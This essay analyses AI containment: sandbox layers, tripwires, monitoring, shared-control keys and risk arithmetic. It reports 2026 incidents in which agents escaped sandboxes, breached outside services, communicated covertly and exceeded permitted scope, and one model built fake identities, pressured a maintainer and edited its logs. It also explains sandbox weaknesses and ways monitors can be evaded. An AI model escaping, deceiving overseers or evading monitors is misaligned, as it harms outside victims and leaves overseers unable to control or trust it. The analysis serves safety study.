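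Open-weight models, which anyone can download, leave a different kind of gap. A container protects the world from such a model only until its developer publishes the weights, after which nobody can recall the copies. A containment rule would therefore also have to forbid publishing the weights of any model that needs a container. It could not withdraw models that are already available. Sixteen H100 chips have enough memory to run DeepSeek-R1, so even the treaty's limit on unmonitored chips would leave such models in use. Scher and colleagues accept this because they want people to keep today's AI. Their proposal works only if the models available when it starts are not yet dangerous, which becomes less certain the longer it is delayed.

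### The cost of waiting

If a safe superintelligence could cure most diseases, delaying it would lead to deaths it could have prevented. Carlsmith describes Nick Bostrom's argument that people alive today would generally gain from a pause of a few years at most. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how fast the danger falls during it, even if the danger starts out very high.

By Carlsmith's figures, about 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is 0.1%. Even if superintelligence removed both dangers, delaying it another year would be worthwhile if that lowered the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower threshold applies to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival.

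Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves with each year of safety research. The first year removes 10 points, the fourth removes 1.25 and the fifth about 0.6. Someone who required each year of waiting to remove at least 0.85 points, to cover both dangers, would wait four years, while someone who required only 0.1 would wait seven. A pause without any safety progress would meet neither requirement, which is why Carlsmith objects to demanding a formal proof of safety before development resumes.

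People could reduce this loss by using the contained system for the most valuable problems in the meantime. In Yampolskiy's example, the system chooses between two cancer drugs with a one-bit answer.

### Who controls the contained system?

A successful container creates a political danger. If the law allows only one or a few sealed sites, the people who run them have sole access to the most powerful technology in the world. They could use it to dominate others militarily or economically, and no competitor would have a comparable system to resist them.

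Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, since it could leave one to ten people at a private company in control of a superintelligence. They argue that their agreement avoids this because nobody would have a superintelligence. That is a good argument for a halt, but it doesn't support a containment requirement, because somebody would then have a superintelligence. Their agreement also gives governments new powers to track researchers and monitor computing, which they admit an authoritarian government could abuse.

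Carlsmith points out that a regulator doesn't need to own what it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers still compete. He worries more about international arrangements, because without a neutral body to approve each project, countries may merge their projects into one or let the strongest country impose its rules. Democracies that pause could also lose their lead to authoritarian states that use the time to catch up. He suggests safeguards such as dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring openness, and writing expiry dates into the rules so that emergency powers don't become permanent.

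The container can enforce some of this division by splitting the decryption keys, so that no single institution can read the AI's output, let alone release the AI. Sharing control also makes persuasion harder. If an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one keyholder, and five of seven must agree, its chance of success is about 1 in 5,700, assuming the keyholders judge independently. They may not, because an argument or a bribe that works on one could work on several.

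Under shared control, a minority with the power to block abuses could also block beneficial uses, such as finding a cure, and five institutions that agree can still misuse the system together. Publishing every output would expose such collusion, but it would also let the AI address the whole world, which a heavy container is meant to prevent. The keyholders could instead publish only their questions and the number of bits they received, and show the answers to a small group of independent reviewers. The public would then know how the keyholders were using the system, but would have to trust the reviewers about its answers.

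## Lighter containment and how much risk it removes

Existing laws and the White House accord let developers choose their own containers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen ones lighter than any of the heavy schemes. A light container is mostly ordinary security tools, all of which have known weaknesses. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues therefore proposed defence in depth, using several overlapping barriers so that one failure does not defeat the whole container.

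The barriers are nested, and the AI runs inside the innermost one. It must break out of each barrier before it can attack the next. Tripwires and a secure reset support the barriers.

| Measure | What it blocks | What it costs | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe programming language | Bugs that let a program take control by corrupting memory | Replacing fast libraries that use older languages | Safe programs often call unsafe libraries, and hardware faults can corrupt memory anyway |
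| Operating-system sandbox | Use of files and functions the program doesn't need | Working out what each program needs | Flaws in the operating system |
| Virtual machine | Direct control of the real hardware | Some speed, and work to make it fit research tools | Flaws in the virtual machine software, and poor protection around graphics chips |
| Restricted network | Contact with the internet and with other experiments | Building substitutes for outside data and services | Wrong settings, and any connection that remains |
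| Tripwires | Further attempts after the first one they detect | Computing power, staff and false alarms | People may ignore them or switch them off |
| Secure reset | Anything the AI leaves behind for a later run | Time, and the loss of useful stored data | It can't recall anything that has already left |

A memory-safe language matters because bugs in the AI's own code may give it its first way out of containment. In C++, a programmer's mistake can let a program overwrite memory it should not touch. Babcock and colleagues suggest that an AGI might trigger such a bug just by thinking about a number too large for the space its code had reserved. Languages such as Rust and Haskell prevent most of these mistakes, but machine-learning libraries often use C++ for speed.

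Graphics chips weaken the isolation a virtual machine provides. They do most of an AI's computing, but in 2016 they shared memory with the host computer without the protections ordinary processors have. Babcock and colleagues added in 2017 that the chips' drivers need low-level access to the hardware, and that no existing sandboxing tool was designed for a cluster of connected machines. The tools were therefore least suited to the hardware on which a large AI does most of its work.

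An AI might bypass its containment through the outputs developers request. If they ask for an image, for example, the AI might hide a message in it or exploit a flaw in the software that displays it. The 2016 survey treats such outputs as especially important to defend because an attack through them can bypass several layers of containment at once.

The 2017 guidelines also recommend keeping certain information from the AI, such as manuals for its own hardware and books on psychology. According to the guidelines, this is more practical than most secrecy because researchers control everything a contained AI learns from. Researchers have mostly lost that advantage with language models, which learn from human writing.

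### When layers share a flaw

Babcock and colleagues found that every major virtual machine and sandbox they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities in the two years before they wrote their guidelines. Using several layers of containment can still work well if each has different flaws, but extra layers add little if one flaw defeats them all.

Suppose a container has three layers, and each fails in 10% of serious escape attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attempts. But suppose a shared flaw, perhaps in the processor they all run on, defeats all three in 5% of attempts. Each layer still fails 10% of the time, but the container fails at least 5% of the time, which is at least fifty times as often as with independent failures.

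| Container | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers that share a flaw | 5.01% |
| The same three, plus a fourth with the same flaw | 5.00% |
| The same three, plus a fourth that fails independently | 0.5% |

A fourth layer with the shared flaw prevents almost no additional failures, while an independent one cuts failures by a factor of ten. The guidelines therefore advise developers to combine tools from different categories. For example, a virtual machine and a network barrier are more independent than two brands of virtual machine on the same processor. Layers can also share a flaw if one engineer configures them all, because a misunderstanding about what the AI needs may lead every layer to allow the same thing.

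Nobody has measured these percentages for a real AI container. Developers can find some shared flaws by listing what each layer depends on, but this won't reveal flaws in parts that everybody trusts.

### Repeated attempts

A program that gives up at the first barrier is much easier to contain than one that keeps trying. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox. A newer model, built to work towards a goal for a long time, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. Tests on the earlier models would therefore have made the same sandbox look stronger than it was.

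If each escape attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one escape. Even an unreliable tripwire greatly reduces this risk. If it detects one in ten failed attempts, and developers permanently stop the system after the first detection, the chance of an escape falls to about 1%, because the tripwire will almost certainly detect a failed attempt before one succeeds.

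Secure reset stops the system from keeping partial successes. Suppose the system has a 10% chance of breaching each of three layers per attempt. If it can save its progress, it needs about ten attempts for each layer, or thirty in total. If developers restore the machines after every failure, it has to breach all three layers in one run, which takes a thousand runs on average.

The 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tripwire. A technical tripwire detects events such as code running where it shouldn't, without needing to know how the AI thinks. A semantic tripwire checks the content of the AI's plans for warning signs, such as an intent to deceive its developers. Babcock and colleagues thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires, because nobody knew what algorithms an AGI would use. Developers can also set traps, such as a false escape route that only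 raises an alarm.

By August 2026, OpenAI had built a system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. If they find something worrying, other automated systems examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. This works best when the model reveals its intentions. OpenAI explained in November that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its plan to cheat.

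False alarms limit how sensitive a tripwire can be. If a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff get 100 false alarms daily. They may start to ignore them or switch the monitor off, which the guidelines warn could be disastrous. It helps to have a second system check the alarms first. If it dismisses 95% of the false ones, only five a day reach a person, but it may also dismiss a real alarm.

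### The breaches of 2026

The models that broke into Hugging Face were running without their usual safety guardrails because OpenAI expected the sandbox to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A software vulnerability let them reach the open internet. Fortune reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named.

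The isolation between agents had failed weeks earlier. OpenAI dates the first entry on an improvised message board to 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked other agents for a missing file. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the July attack. Isolation between tests is one of the six requirements from 2016, and it is easy to neglect when developers are worried about internet access.

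An OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. But the leaders who had to respond in July did not know about the board or understand how significant the communication was. More sensitive detectors would not have solved this problem, since people had already seen the warning signs.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded attack through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have left ample time to stop them. But OpenAI already knew about this attack before the test, so the replay is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

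The escape on 20 September tested the monitoring in practice. The monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but according to Clubic the model carried on for almost two and a half hours after the alert. A response that slow would still have been in time in July, when the agents took more than a day to reach their target, but it would be too late if an escaped model could do its damage in an hour.

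Anthropic's evaluations failed for a more ordinary reason. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that they were misconfigured and dated back to April. Anthropic found the first signs of the problem only in late July, so some of it may have gone unnoticed for about three months. ETV Bharat lists Google among other companies affected by similar cases.

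Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* argues that the OpenAI and Anthropic models were pursuing the objectives people had given them, in environments that proved less reliable than expected. If so, these were the kind of accidents that light containment is supposed to prevent. A second network barrier, configured by different people, might have stopped several of them without slowing the models.

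The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a related problem with an evaluation that began on 25 July. It had deliberately allowed live internet access so that agents could download tools and work under realistic conditions. The instructions told the agents which networks to attack and named several systems as out of bounds, so containment depended largely on the agents obeying them. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 cases in which agents exceeded the permitted scope, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving models from another laboratory.

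Scientific American reports that in a test at the institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 researched the people who maintained a real open-source project, created fake online identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. When somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. General monitoring detected unusual network traffic, and the final barrier was the maintainer, who rejected the code. Developers can't count on a stranger being that careful.

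### What the red team found

In 2016 Babcock and colleagues suggested putting a security researcher in the position of a contained AGI to see what the researcher could do. OpenAI has since put its own strongest models in that position, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains.

OpenAI had cut most outside connections after July but kept some to services for measurement, logging and authentication. Business Standard quotes the company as saying the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of those services. The agents also escaped from virtual machines and found ways for supposedly isolated agents to communicate through shared hardware.

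The layers were more secure together than separately, since none of these flaws gave the agents an easy route to the internet that the monitors would miss. TechCentral.ie reports OpenAI's claim that its monitoring currently catches every attempt to bypass security. This is the best evidence so far that layers can compensate for one another's flaws, but it comes from the company that built them. It also doesn't rule out routes that were difficult to exploit, or easy to exploit but visible to the monitors.

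Much of the containment therefore depends on the monitors, and outside reviewers found gaps in them. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported findings from a pilot review on 22 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one of the flaws could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

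Even a large test with no successful escape is limited proof that containment works. A common statistical rule is that if nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. After 300 serious attempts without an undetected escape, the rate could be as high as 1% per attempt, which is high for a system that runs all year. The rule also applies only if future attackers resemble the ones in the test, and a more capable model would not.

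Red-teaming improves security outside the company that pays for it. OpenAI contributed fixes to widely used software, including the Linux kernel, the operating-system component that many other developers' containers rely on. It also reported a flaw in the compression tool Brotli. The underlying bug had been fixed in the source code in February, before anyone knew it affected security, but no new version was released at the time. Fixes protect only the people who receive them, so a shared tool needs someone to distribute updates as well as someone to find flaws.

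### One strong container or eight weaker ones

Whether a weak measure that spreads widely prevents more disasters than a strong measure that few developers adopt is partly a question of arithmetic.

In the earlier example, ten teams each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 40%. If one team adopts a heavy measure that cuts its own risk by 95%, the total falls only to 37%, because the other nine teams' risk is unchanged. If eight teams adopt a light measure that cuts their risk by 30%, the total falls to 32%.

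The light measure wins here, but several reasonable changes to the assumptions reverse the result.

| Assumptions | Total risk with the heavy measure | Total risk with the light measure |
|---|---|---|
| One team adopts the heavy measure, or eight adopt the light one | 37% | 32% |
| Three teams adopt the heavy measure | 31% | 32% |
| The light measure cuts risk by only 10% | 37% | 38% |
| The light measure does not work at all | 37% | 40% |
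| Teams with the light measure take more risks, so their risk before the cut is 7% | 37% | 40% |
| One team starts with a 30% risk and the others with 1.7% each, and the riskiest team adopts either measure | 16% | 30% |

If all teams are equally dangerous, the measures can be roughly compared by multiplying the number of adopters by the fraction of risk removed. The heavy measure scores 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 and the light one 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. With eight adopters, the light measure would match a single heavy container if it cut each adopter's risk by only about 12%. The heavy measure would outscore the light one if three teams adopted it, which is more than competition has produced so far but not many for a regulator to require.

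The result changes most when risk is unequal across teams. If one team is far ahead and its system is by far the most dangerous, heavy containment of that system removes more risk than light containment of almost every system. That team may also have the largest lead to give up for safety. But if a tenfold slowdown makes it lose the lead, another team will soon have the most dangerous system, probably without heavy containment.

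Developers can combine the two approaches. If one team uses the heavy measure and eight of the other nine use the light one, the total risk in the original example falls to 29%. Most of the improvement still comes from the light measure.

### Systems that outgrow the container

All these calculations treat the light measure as equally effective against every system. Babcock and colleagues never claimed that, least of all for a self-improving AGI. In 2017 they saw no reason to think that any existing sandbox could withstand an intelligence greater than a human's. If most of the danger comes from superintelligence, light containers mainly reduce the smaller risk from weaker systems.

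Suppose 30% of the total risk comes from systems that a light container could hold. A measure that removes half of that risk lowers the total by 15%, and even a perfect light container could not lower it by more than 30%. Someone who thinks these systems account for 80% of the total risk will value the same container far more. People who disagree about light containment often disagree about this share, and better sandboxes won't resolve that disagreement.

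The breaches of 2026 show that the first part is not zero. Systems well short of superintelligence broke into companies that had nothing to do with the tests. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Preventing such accidents would be worthwhile even if a light container did nothing against more capable later systems.

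Early failures can also improve protection against later systems if developers respond to them, as OpenAI did after July and again in September. A company that ran its agents without barriers or monitoring would have learned much less about which barriers fail.

The 2017 guidelines are designed to make this kind of tightening easier. A light container uses some of the layers in a medium one, which uses some of the layers in a heavy one. A team that already has trustworthy logs, virtual machines and a reset procedure can therefore add stronger layers without rebuilding everything. If it had none of these when it first saw a dangerous ability, it would probably have to stop work for months or continue without protection.

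The time this gives developers depends on how fast the AI's abilities grow. The guidelines distinguish a soft takeoff, in which AGI improves gradually, from a hard takeoff, in which it improves very rapidly after some critical point, perhaps by redesigning itself. In a soft takeoff, a system is likely to make several clumsy, failed escape attempts before it becomes capable of a good one. In a hard takeoff, it might go from harmless to uncontainable within a single training run, with only the light container in place. The guidelines note that experts disagree considerably about which will happen.

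### False confidence

A container can also make people less careful. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI left off the usual guardrails because it trusted the sandbox. Evaluators have a legitimate reason to do this, because they want to know what a model can do without guardrails. The UK AI Security Institute switched off safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol for the same purpose. But a team that removes guardrails because it trusts the sandbox then has only the sandbox to rely on.

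The effect does not have to be large to cancel the benefit. In the example with ten teams, a 30% reduction lowers a 5% risk to 3.5%. If a team responds to the container by running more dangerous experiments, and these raise its underlying risk to just over 7%, its risk with the container returns to 5%. The team may be worse off in practice, because it now believes it is safer.

Written safety cases could limit this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. A team that has to explain in writing why its container is adequate must state its assumptions, such as that the virtual machine and the network barrier will not fail for the same reason. A reviewer can then test those assumptions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because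 each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict. A safety case also does little good if the same people write it, approve it and want the run to start.

### Failures that nobody notices

Developers can only tighten a container after a failure if they know it has failed. The record from 2026 is discouraging, since Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations went unnoticed for months and OpenAI's review found incidents affecting other organisations that the company had not dealt with when they happened. These systems mostly weren't trying to stay hidden for long. A system that wanted to remain undetected could behave well in tests and wait, and the absence of alarms would then falsely reassure developers.

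Light containment therefore needs at least one source of information that the AI cannot alter. In the British test, Mythos 5 edited its own earlier activity, but the unusual traffic still appeared in the institute's network monitoring. Logs on separate machines can provide the same kind of evidence. Outside victims can too, although they find out too late to prevent the harm. An independent review like the one by METR and Redwood adds another check, because the reviewers have less reason to assume that the developer's monitors work.

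None of these checks would reliably expose a superintelligence that understood all of them. The checks are much more useful against the systems of 2026, which often left plain traces of what they had done. Developers would get the most from light containers by deciding in advance which events should make them stop a run or move to a stronger container, because after an alarm they will be under pressure to call it false and carry on.
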